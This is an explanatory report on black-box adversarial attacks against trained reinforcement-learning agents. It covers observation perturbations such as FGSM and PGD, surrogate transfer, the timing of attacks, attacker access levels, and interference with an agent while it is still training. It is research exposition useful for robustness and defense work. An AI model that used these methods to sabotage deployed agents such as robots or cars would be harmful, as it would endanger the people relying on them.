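# How black-box attacks on reinforcement-learning agents use timing and sequence information

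## Trained agents, observations and adversarial perturbations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and then faces a new situation in which it must act again. Researchers have trained such agents to play Atari games and Go, control robots and drive cars. Many of these agents choose their actions with neural networks, and a small, carefully computed change to a neural network's input can change its output. An attacker who can tamper with an agent's observations can use such changes to alter its actions. Because the agent acts repeatedly, the attacker can also choose when to interfere, and can first study a record of the agent's earlier behaviour.

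*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) separates attacks during learning, where the adversary tampers with the training data, from attacks at test time, where the adversary manipulates the inputs of a trained model. This report covers tampering with observations after training, and leaves out poisoned training data, which has its own literature.

### States, actions and returns

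Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a convenient running example. Each player moves a paddle up and down, a player who misses the ball loses the point, and the game ends when one side has 21 points. Time advances in discrete steps, numbered $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$

| Term | Meaning | In Pong |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_t$ | Everything that determines how the game can continue | The contents of the console's memory |
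| Observation $o_t$ | The part of the state that reaches the agent | One screen image |
| Action $a_t$ | The agent's choice at step $t$ | Move up, move down or stay |
| Reward $r_t$ | The number that the environment returns for that step | +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, otherwise 0 |
| Policy $\pi$ | The rule that turns observations into actions | A neural network |
| Episode | One run from start to end | One game |

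The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. In the formula of Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the return from step $t$ to the last step $T$ is

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the present return. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of rewards, which is how *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) defines it. Discounting matters mostly for training. Huang and colleagues measure an attack's damage using the undiscounted return, averaged over ten episodes.

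If the next state depends only on the current state and action (perhaps with some randomness), the task is a Markov decision process. An agent that receives the current state can then act optimally without remembering earlier ones. Often the agent receives only an observation, and the task is then a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, define a POMDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and possible observations, and by the probability of each observation in each state. Many attack papers use $s_t$ for what is strictly an observation, and Lin and colleagues note that their "state" is just the image the agent receives.

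### Why Pong needs more than one image

A single Pong image shows the positions of the ball and both paddles but not the ball's velocity, so a player cannot tell from it which way the ball is travelling or where to put the paddle. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses this example. The full state of an Atari game is the console's 128 bytes of memory, which often cannot be recovered from one screen.

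The usual remedy is frame stacking, which means giving the policy the last few images together. Mnih and colleagues convert each 210 × 160 colour image to greyscale, shrink and crop it to 84 × 84 pixels, and stack the last four, so that the network receives

$$x_t = (o_{t-3},\, o_{t-2},\, o_{t-1},\, o_t),$$

a block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. At the start of an episode there are no earlier images, and some implementations, including the one in *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022), repeat the first image to fill the stack. The agent also skips frames: it picks a new action only on every third or fourth frame and repeats the old action in between. Atari video runs at 60 frames a second, so an agent that uses every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, and its stack reaches back a fifth of a second from the newest image to the oldest.

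Hausknecht and Stone found no game among the 49 in the standard Atari test set that remained partially observable given four frames. To study partial observability, they therefore built a version of Pong in which each screen goes blank with probability one half. Their agent takes one image at a time and carries information forward in a recurrent layer, a part of the network whose internal values persist from step to step. On the ordinary games, it scored about as well on average as the frame-stacking agent.

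The stack matters to an attacker because most of the policy's input is already in the past. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, therefore let the attacker change only the current observation. If $\delta_t$ is the change, the policy receives

$$\hat{x}_t = (o_{t-3},\, o_{t-2},\, o_{t-1},\, o_t + \delta_t).$$

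Huang and colleagues instead compute the change for the policy's whole input, which in their experiments is all four images. Taken literally, this lets the attacker rewrite images the agent has already stored, which is a considerably stronger power than altering only the current image. But an attacker restricted to the current image still affects later inputs, because an image altered before the agent stores it stays in the stack for the next three decisions.

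### The agent after training

During training an agent has to try actions it does not yet think best, or it would never discover better ones. A common scheme is ε-greedy exploration: with probability ε the agent picks a random action, and otherwise it picks the action it rates highest. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training. (This ε has nothing to do with the ε that measures the size of a perturbation below; both uses are standard.)

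Zhao and colleagues assume a victim in evaluation mode, meaning that training has stopped and random exploration is off. The network's parameters are then fixed, so the agent does not adapt to the attack, and older recordings of its play still reflect its current behaviour. An agent that always takes its top-rated action also responds to the same input the same way every time. Agents whose policy outputs probabilities may still sample their actions from them, which makes single actions harder to predict.

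Three training algorithms recur in the attack experiments.

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate each action's Q-value, the return to expect from taking that action and playing optimally afterwards, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trains an "actor" that outputs action probabilities alongside a "critic" that estimates the value of each state, using many copies of the agent in parallel; A2C is the variant in which the copies update in step with one another.
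- Rainbow, from Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, is DQN with six later improvements added at once, among them learning the whole distribution of possible returns instead of its mean, and replacing ε-greedy exploration with noise inside the network.

Schott and colleagues still list Rainbow among the most effective algorithms, along with others such as PPO and SAC. They class DQN as a foundation for later methods.

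### Measuring a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change $\delta$ to the victim's input, small by some chosen measure, that pushes the output in a direction the attacker wants. There are two common ways to define it formally. Lin and colleagues define an adversarial example as the smallest change that alters the network's output. The second definition, which Schott and colleagues also give, fixes a perturbation budget ε and takes the change within it that alters the output most. Experiments on agents often use the second because it makes attacks easy to compare at equal size.

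Size usually means one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.84. Zhao and colleagues show a Pong perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.62. If it covers one image of that size, it must change at least about 3,800 of the 7,056 pixels.

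L2 figures are not directly comparable across tasks. Cartpole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, has only four input numbers, so an L2 norm of 0.62 means that at least one of them changed by at least 0.31.

Huang and colleagues found that an attacker with full access to the network could often cut the agent's return by half or more with an L-infinity budget of only 0.001. Changes that small are lost when the image is stored with the usual 8 bits per pixel, so an attacker who could only alter the picture on the screen could not deliver them. The attacker would have to alter the input after the software has converted the pixels to higher-precision numbers.

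### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs a loss function $J(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how far the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ is from a target $y$ on input $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ tells the attacker, for each input number, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM moves every number by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

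$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

If a pixel would leave the valid range, the attacker clips it back.

A policy has no correct label to use as $y$, unlike an image classifier, so Huang and colleagues use the action the policy ranks highest, assuming that a well-trained agent is usually right. Raising the loss then means making that action less likely. DQN selects actions with a hard maximum, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so they convert its Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, but only to compute the perturbation.

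Suppose a toy Pong agent observes only the ball's height relative to the paddle, $x_1$, and the ball's vertical velocity, $x_2$. It computes the score $z = 3x_1 + x_2$ and assigns probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to moving up and the remaining probability to moving down. In deployment it takes the more likely action, so it moves up whenever $z$ is positive.

Let the ball be slightly above the paddle and falling slowly, $x = (0.15, -0.15)$. Then $z = 0.45 - 0.15 = 0.30$, the probability of "up" is 0.574, and the agent moves up. The loss is $J = -\ln \sigma(z)$, and its gradient is

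$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - 0.574)\,(3,\,1) = (-1.28,\,-0.43).$$

Both signs are negative, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM gives $\delta = (-0.1, -0.1)$ and a perturbed input of $(0.05, -0.25)$. The new score is $0.15 - 0.25 = -0.10$, so the probability of "up" falls to 0.475 and the agent moves down.

Of the four ways to move both inputs by exactly 0.1, only this one flips the action. The smallest L-infinity budget that can flip it is just over 0.075, since the score can fall by at most $4\varepsilon$. Under an L2 budget, the attacker does best by moving along the gradient itself, which changes $x_1$ three times as much as $x_2$. With the same L2 length as before (0.141), the score falls to −0.15 instead of −0.10.

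The toy policy needs a change as large as 0.1 because it has so few inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of real networks to their many inputs, across which tiny changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, FGSM shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shift is 0.02 times the average weight for two inputs and about 70 times the average weight for the 7,056 pixels of an Atari image. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to work.

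FGSM is exact for a linear score like the toy one. For a deep network it is an approximation, and as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, its design goal was speed, not the smallest possible perturbation. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with $k$ counting the attacker's steps rather than the game's,

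$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the set of allowed inputs. For an L-infinity budget, it moves any number more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. On the toy policy with $\alpha = 0.04$, three steps would bring the total change in each input to 0.04, then 0.08, then 0.12, which the projection cuts to 0.10. PGD reaches the same result as FGSM here because the gradient of a linear score never changes direction. In a deep network the direction can change between steps, and PGD adjusts to it by recomputing the gradient at each step.

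Mądry and colleagues tested how reliable this search is on image classifiers by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjecture that no other gradient-based method will do much better. Each PGD step requires a gradient computation, and these add up over a game, which Zhao and colleagues note can contain thousands of decisions.

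### Surrogates, transfer and queries

Both methods need the gradient of the victim's network, which a white-box attacker has. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradients, but what else the attacker may know or do varies considerably between papers.

An attacker who lacks the victim's gradient can train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and applies it to the victim. The perturbation's effect on the victim is called transfer. Huang and colleagues used a separately trained policy for the same game as their surrogate. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to predict the victim's actions from recordings of its play. In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train what they call a shadow model. One measure of transfer is the flip rate, the share of attacked decisions in which the victim's action changes.

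A surrogate can imitate the victim well and still produce perturbations that fail against it. Suppose the attacker of the toy policy has trained a surrogate with the score $3x_1 - x_2 - 0.3$. At $x = (0.15, -0.15)$ this score is 0.30, the same as the victim's, so the two models choose the same action with the same probability. But the surrogate has the wrong sign on velocity. FGSM on the surrogate gives $\delta = (-0.1, +0.1)$, which flips the surrogate's action but only lowers the victim's score to 0.10, so the victim still moves up. For a perturbation to transfer, the two models must respond similarly to small changes in the input, and matching actions during ordinary play does not guarantee this.

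The attacker may instead be able to query the victim, which means submitting an input and seeing the victim's output. With enough queries, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the output changes. In the toy policy, two extra queries would be enough, one for each input, if the victim reveals its probabilities. If it reveals only the action, both queries might return "up".

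## Why attacking an agent differs from attacking a static classifier

FGSM, PGD and the use of surrogates all come from research on image classifiers. A static classifier takes one input and returns one label, and that label has no influence on the next input. An attacker who wants a wrong label looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most within the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

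The attack has succeeded as soon as the label changes, whichever wrong label comes out. An attacker who wants an agent to fail must lower its return over a whole episode. For an episode of $L$ steps, Lin and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} \mathbb{E}[R_1], \qquad b_t\in\{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t\le\Gamma,$$

where the victim receives $o_t + b_t\delta_t$ at step $t$. The switch $b_t$ is 1 if the attacker perturbs that step and 0 otherwise, and $\Gamma$ caps the number of attacked steps. The observations $o_t$ are not a fixed list, since each one depends on the victim's earlier actions and therefore on the earlier perturbations.

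Running FGSM at every step amounts to solving the classifier problem $L$ times. Lin and colleagues call this the uniform attack and regard it as a direct extension of classifier attacks, because the attacker computes each perturbation independently. They give several reasons why attacking agents requires a different approach, as do Zhao and colleagues, but some of those reasons also apply to classifiers.

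### No true labels

Lin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both list the lack of correct labels as a difference between agents and classifiers. This hardly matters to an attacker who only wants to flip an action, since the victim's preferred action can serve as the label, as it did for Huang and colleagues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) use the same substitute for defense in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They train DQN agents to keep their top action under perturbation, and observe that the task resembles robust classification if the top action is treated as the correct label. Classifier attacks do not strictly need true labels either, since an attacker can aim just to change the output.

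The missing label matters more when the attacker wants to know how much harm changing an action does. The victim's preferred action may be a poor one, so changing it could help the victim. Even when the preferred action is right, some alternatives can be much more harmful than others. If a Pong agent should move up, staying put may still let it reach the ball in time, while moving down may not. The attacker needs to know the difference in Q-value between the preferred action and the one the perturbation would cause. A white-box attacker can read estimates of these values from a DQN victim's network, but an attacker who sees only the chosen actions has to get the difference some other way.

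### Correlated observations

An agent's successive observations are correlated, and Lin and colleagues object that the uniform attack ignores this. The correlation distinguishes agents from classifiers of single images, but not from all classifiers, since video classifiers also receive correlated frames.

Another difference, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that the agent stores images their attacker cannot modify. If the policy reads a stack of four images, the attacker controls a quarter of its input at the first decision of the attack, half at the second, and all of it only from the fourth on. The same delay would protect a video classifier that reads four frames at a time.

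Because an agent's successive observations are correlated, an attacker with recordings can learn what usually comes next, and a defender can check whether a new observation fits the ones before it.

### Actions that change later observations

The strongest of the claimed differences is that an agent's actions affect its later inputs. If a Pong agent moves down instead of up, its paddle is somewhere else in the next image, and the agent has to play on from there. Classifiers of recorded inputs don't have this feedback, so a video classifier that mislabels one frame still receives the same next frame.

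Schott and colleagues point out that tampering with an observation doesn't change the true state of the environment, so it affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. This holds exactly for a policy that reads only the latest observation, as they assume. With frame stacking, an altered image can leave the current action unchanged but still change one of the next three actions.

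The difference disappears in a task with a single step, because the return is just the reward for one action. If the right action earns 1 and every other action earns 0, lowering the return is the same problem as causing a misclassification. If the wrong actions earn different amounts, the attacker faces a classifier for which some mistakes are worse than others, but the problem still involves only one input.

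Feedback also makes attacks harder to prepare. A perturbation computed for step 50 of a recorded game is useful only if the game under attack still resembles the recording at step 50, and it may not after one successful flip. Zhao and colleagues found that their attacks weakened once under way. They hypothesize that a surrogate trained on ordinary play predicts poorly in the unfamiliar situations the attack creates.

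### Wrong actions that often cost little

Zhao and colleagues argue that a single wrong action does not usually disrupt an agent seriously. Lin and colleagues show one harmless and one harmful perturbation in a game of Pong. The perturbation at step 25 had no effect on the score because the ball was far from the paddle. At step 84, when the ball was close, a perturbation changed the agent's action from "up" to "down", and the agent then missed the ball.

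How often this holds depends on the task. Pong gives a player time to recover from most mistakes, but in an example from Zhang and colleagues, a car that plans its route from its GPS position can crash after an error near a wall. An action can also be harmful at a step without a reward, because a Pong player may lose the point many steps after the mistake that caused the loss.

Some flipped actions do much more damage than others, so the number of flips is a poor guide to the total damage. Suppose an episode has three steps, and the total loss is the sum of the losses from each flip.

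| Step | Loss if the action flips | Chance that an attack flips it | Expected loss from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

Perturbing steps 1 and 2 causes 1.8 flips and a loss of 0.9 on average, while perturbing only step 3 causes 0.3 flips and a loss of 3. The second attack does more than three times the damage, even though its flip rate is 30% rather than 90%. Step 3 remains the better target until its chance of flipping drops below 0.09. An experiment that reports only flip rates would rank the less damaging attack higher.

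Losses need not add up, since a flip can change what happens next. Suppose a flip at step 2 moves the agent somewhere that makes its action at step 3 irrelevant. Attacking both steps then gives an expected loss of

$$0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times 3 = 1.2,$$

which is less than the 3 from attacking step 3 alone. The extra attack protects the victim. Or suppose that a flip at step 2 doubles the chance of a flip at step 3, to 0.6. Attacking both steps now gives

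$$0.9\times(1+6) + 0.1\times 3 = 6.6,$$

compared with 3.9 if the two steps had nothing to do with each other.

If a policy always takes its top-rated action, and no perturbation within the budget can change that action at any step, then the attack cannot change the return. Zhang and colleagues obtained this guarantee for a Pong agent against changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, by proving that the action would stay the same at every frame of its games. A guarantee is much harder to get when some actions can change. Researchers can certify an upper limit on a classifier's test error, but Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible to certify a return for most reinforcement-learning tasks, because the dynamics and rewards are too complex.

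### The 2^L choices of when to attack

An attacker who can perturb or skip each of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible attack schedules, or about $10^{301}$ for a thousand steps. Lin and colleagues note that their optimisation problem grows exponentially with $L$, and they use a heuristic to pick the steps.

An attacker who may alter up to $\Gamma$ of a thousand unrelated photographs also has a huge number of options, but can score each photograph separately and choose the best ones. The number of options alone therefore does not make the problem hard. The same method works for the three-step example as long as losses add up. It fails when one flip changes the value of another, which happens because the agent's actions change what follows.

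Even then, the attacker does not have to compare all the schedules, because it can decide at each step based on what has happened so far. In the three-step example with additive losses and a limit of one attack, the attacker can plan by working backwards. An attack at step 3 adds a loss of 3. At step 2, attacking adds 0.9 and waiting allows 3, so the attacker waits. At step 1, attacking adds 0 and waiting still allows 3, so it waits then too.

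### The attacker's own decision process

Reasoning backwards in this way is a standard method for solving a Markov decision process, and Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker who faces a fixed victim is solving one. Their framework, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, extends the ordinary kind with a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, which contains the states that the attacker may show the victim in place of $s$. The attacker uses a rule $\nu$ to pick one of them, the victim acts on $\nu(s)$, and the environment moves on from the true state $s$. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the attacked agent as following a different, adversarial policy.

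By the theorem, if the victim's policy $\pi$ is fixed, the attack that minimizes the victim's expected discounted return from every state is the optimal policy of an ordinary Markov decision process.

- The state is the true state $s$.
- The attacker's action is the state $\hat{s}$ that it shows the victim. A large penalty rules out any choice outside $B(s)$.
- The next state is $s'$ with probability $\hat{p}(s'\mid s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat{s})\,p(s'\mid s,a)$, where $p$ gives the environment's own transition probabilities.
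- The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

From the attacker's side, then, the victim is part of the environment. The victim's value under the best attack, written $\tilde{V}$, satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\tilde{V}(s')\big].$$

A step-by-step attack leaves out the term $\gamma\tilde{V}(s')$. If $\gamma = 0$, the term vanishes and the attacker minimises only the immediate reward. For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to $\tilde{V}$. An optimal attack exists under the same mild conditions as an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process, and it never needs to be random.

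Their smallest example has three states and two actions, A and B. Action B gives a reward of 1 in state 1, action A gives a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3, and the other choices give nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that always picks the rewarded action has a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ from every state. An attacker who can show the victim any state shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The victim then picks the wrong action every time and gets a total reward of 0.

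The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The victim's policy does not change, and it uses only the state shown at that moment.
- The attacker sees the true state and applies the same rule at every step.
- $B(s)$ limits the size of each perturbation, but nothing limits how many steps the attacker perturbs.

Some of these are easy to relax. To allow for a cap on the number of attacks, the state can also record how many are left, as in the backward calculation above. To allow for a victim with memory, the state can include the contents of that memory, though an outside attacker could not normally see them.

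The theorem also helps explain when a record of past behaviour is useful to an attacker. An optimal rule for a Markov decision process needs only the current state, so an attacker that meets all the assumptions and knows $\pi$ and the environment's dynamics gains nothing from a record of earlier steps. A black-box attacker does not know $\pi$, and recordings are one way to learn about it. It may also see only part of the state. In the general model of Schott and colleagues, the attacker's task is a partially observable decision process, in which earlier observations can reveal what the current one leaves out.

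### Attacking actions and attacking return

An attacker can also learn the optimal attack by trial and error. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second neural network to perturb a victim's observations and rewarded it with the negative of the victim's reward. The method needs no gradients from the victim. The victims were simulated robots trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

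For comparison, the team ran an attack called maximal action difference, which pushes the victim's action as far as possible from its normal one. This objective is close to the one used against classifiers, but adapted to actions that are continuous forces instead of labels. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes, and all attacks on a given robot had the same L-infinity budget.

| Simulated robot | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Learned attack on return |
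|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

The learned attack did more damage than maximal action difference on all four robots. It made Ant and HalfCheetah travel backwards, which earns negative reward. Zhang and colleagues report the lowest reward from several training settings of the learned attack, which favours it somewhat. They gave the same advantage to an older attack that follows estimates of the victim's future reward. That attack reduced the reward to 268 on Ant and 489 on HalfCheetah, also doing far more damage than maximal action difference. On these tasks, trying to lower the victim's return was clearly more harmful than trying to change its actions as much as possible.

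To learn the attack, however, the attacker must run the victim many times under perturbation and see its rewards, which someone with only recordings cannot do.

The same experiments show that changing an agent's actions does not always make them worse. An Ant agent that the team had trained to resist perturbations did better under random noise, averaging 4,986 compared with 4,292 without an attack.

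### What the differences mean for each side

Feedback and the choice of timing mostly help the attacker, who can save its effort for a moment when a mistake does more harm or use one flip to set up another. Without an attacker, a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every state, and that policy need not be random. Zhang and colleagues proved that the defender loses both guarantees under the strongest attack, at least for policies that use only the current input.

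Their three-state example shows why. A policy that chooses A or B by coin toss has a value of 50 from every state, because the attacker cannot influence a choice that ignores the input. A policy that always plays A has a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 and 0 from state 1. To do better from state 1 without doing worse from the others, the victim would have to sometimes play B when it sees state 1 and always play A when it sees state 2 or 3. The attacker would then show it state 1 when it is really in state 2 or 3, which would lower its value there. No policy is best from all three states, so the defender has to decide which states matter most.

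The defender does have a general bound on the damage, but it is weak. Zhang and colleagues show that the largest loss of value from any state is at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\,R_{\max}\,D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size and $D$ is the largest shift in action probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this comes to about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}D$. But returns can only range from $-100R_{\max}$ to $100R_{\max}$, so no attack can cost more than $200R_{\max}$ in any case. The bound is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.01. For a policy that always takes its top action, $D$ is 1 as soon as a single action can flip anywhere. The bound therefore cannot tell a harmless flip from a ruinous one.

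Other differences favour the defender. The victim can often recover from a wrong action, and changing its action at unimportant moments wastes the attacker's budget. Correlated observations can also help an agent that remembers them. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built a small grid world with a target and several traps, in which the attacker could show the agent a cell next to its true position. The agent stored its policy in a table, not a neural network. It reached the target easily without an attack, but the best attack repeatedly sent it into a trap. The weakness was in the policy itself, which chose the right action for the cell shown to the agent, even when the agent was in a different cell.

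Against a fixed attack, the agent's problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which its past observations and actions carry information about its true state. Zhang and colleagues solved this problem for the grid world with an existing planning algorithm, which produced a controller with only eight memory states. The controller scored close to the maximum under the same attack, but that attack did not adapt to the new controller. Solvers of this kind can also handle only environments much smaller than those in modern deep reinforcement learning.

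## What a black-box attacker can see, query and change

In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the attacker sees the true state and knows how the victim responds to every input. Black-box attackers know less, though how much they know varies between papers. Some papers let the attacker run the simulator in which the victim trained. Others give it only recordings of the victim's behavior, or let it show the victim any image and see which action the victim takes.

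### Knowledge, observation, queries and alteration

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) labels each attack by whether it requires knowledge of the victim's architecture, knowledge of its parameters, or the ability to query it. A fuller description of an attacker covers four kinds of access.

- Knowledge is what the attacker has before it meets the victim. It can include the architecture (the type, number and size of the network's layers), the training algorithm and its settings, and the environment. An attacker who can run the environment can train agents of its own.
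- Observation is what the attacker reads while the victim works: its inputs, its actions and sometimes its rewards. Old recordings may be enough to train a surrogate, but an attacker who wants to tailor a perturbation to the present input has to read that input first.
- Querying lets the attacker try the victim on chosen inputs. The output may be a full set of Q-values or only an action.
- Alteration is the power to change what the victim receives. It may extend to the whole stack of images or only to the newest one.

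An attacker who can return the environment to an earlier state has more than query access. A query at step 84 of a Pong game shows whether a perturbation changes the victim's action from "up" to "down". To measure how much reward the victim loses from that change, the attacker must play on from step 84 with the perturbation, restore the game, and play on without it. Many simulators can save and restore a state, but an attacker cannot rewind a robot on a road. If the victim has a recurrent layer, even plain queries are harder, because each one changes the victim's memory unless the attacker can reset it.

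### What six papers require

Two of the six papers in the table below have not appeared earlier in this report. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes an attack on an agent that is still learning. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), which uses the history of an attack to build each new perturbation. SEBA is by Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), a different team from Huang and colleagues (2017).

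None of these attackers has the victim's parameters. "Environment" means that the attacker can run it.

| Attack | Architecture | Training algorithm | Environment | What the attacker reads | Queries on chosen inputs | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2017), surrogate from the same algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Current input | None | All four stacked images |
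| Huang and colleagues (2017), surrogate from another algorithm | Yes | No | Yes | Current input | None | All four stacked images |
| Behzadan and Munir | Not exactly | Yes | Yes | Inputs, actions and rewards, live | None | All four stacked images, during training |
| Xiao and colleagues, transfer | No | Not stated | Yes | Current input | None | Current input |
| Xiao and colleagues, imitation | No | Not stated | Not stated | Current input | Before the attack, for Q-values | Current input |
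| Xiao and colleagues, finite differences | No | Not stated | Not stated | Current input | During the attack, two per input number | Current input |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | No | No | Inputs and actions, in 500 recorded episodes and live | None | Newest image only |
| SEBA, Huang, Jin and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Inputs, actions and rewards before the attack, then the current input | 400,000 to 800,000 before the attack, for actions | Current input |
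| AAT, He and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Inputs and actions, live | None | Current input |

### Transfer between policies and between algorithms

In 2017, Huang and colleagues published what they describe as the first experiments on adversarial examples against trained agents. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and trained agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three of the best. They then computed FGSM perturbations on one policy and applied them to another, for every available pairing.

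Perturbations did the most damage when the attacker had the victim's own network. They did less when the surrogate was trained with the same algorithm from a different random start, and less again when it was trained with a different algorithm. Even then, they lowered the return significantly in most games, especially with larger budgets. The paper shows the size of these losses only as curves. The one number it highlights, a loss of 50% or more at a budget of 0.001, is for white-box attacks, not transfer attacks.

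A third way of measuring a perturbation's size is the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the input numbers. Under this measure, perturbations computed on a network trained with a different algorithm worked almost as well as those from the victim's own network for most games and algorithms. Huang and colleagues match the L1 budget to an L-infinity budget of ε by allowing a total change of ε times the number of inputs. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the best use of this budget was to draw a false ball below the real one, which a person could see. Such changes may transfer well because any policy that has learned to follow the ball is likely to react to a second one.

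All the policies in these experiments used the same architecture and image preprocessing, so an attacker who did not know the algorithm still knew both.

In a similar recent comparison by He et al., a DQN agent playing Breakout averaged 355.83 points without an attack, 34.30 under white-box FGSM, and 118.32 when the attacker computed the perturbations on substitute policies. FGSM removed 90% of the score with the victim's gradients and 67% without them. For agents trained with A3C, TRPO and PPO, the losses were 90 to 92% with the gradients and 69% without them. The substitutes were trained with other algorithms (A2C, ACER and ACKTR), but they too were trained in the victim's environment.

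The white-box attack cut the score of the PPO agent, the strongest of the four, from 426.58 points to 40.56, a loss of 90.5%. The black-box attack cut it to 130.26.

### Interfering with an agent that is still learning

Behzadan and Munir want the victim, a DQN agent learning Pong, to learn a losing policy. Before the victim starts, their attacker trains a DQN of its own with the score reversed, so that it learns to lose. It also sets up a replica of the victim with random weights. Then, at every step of the victim's training, the attacker

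1. reads the victim's state, action and reward, and the state that follows;
2. looks up the action that the losing policy would take in that next state;
3. computes a perturbation that makes the replica prefer this action;
4. trains the replica on the same step, and passes the perturbed state to the victim.

*Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) reports that the victim's reward fell below that of an unattacked agent at 12 epochs of training, and that the victim kept losing.

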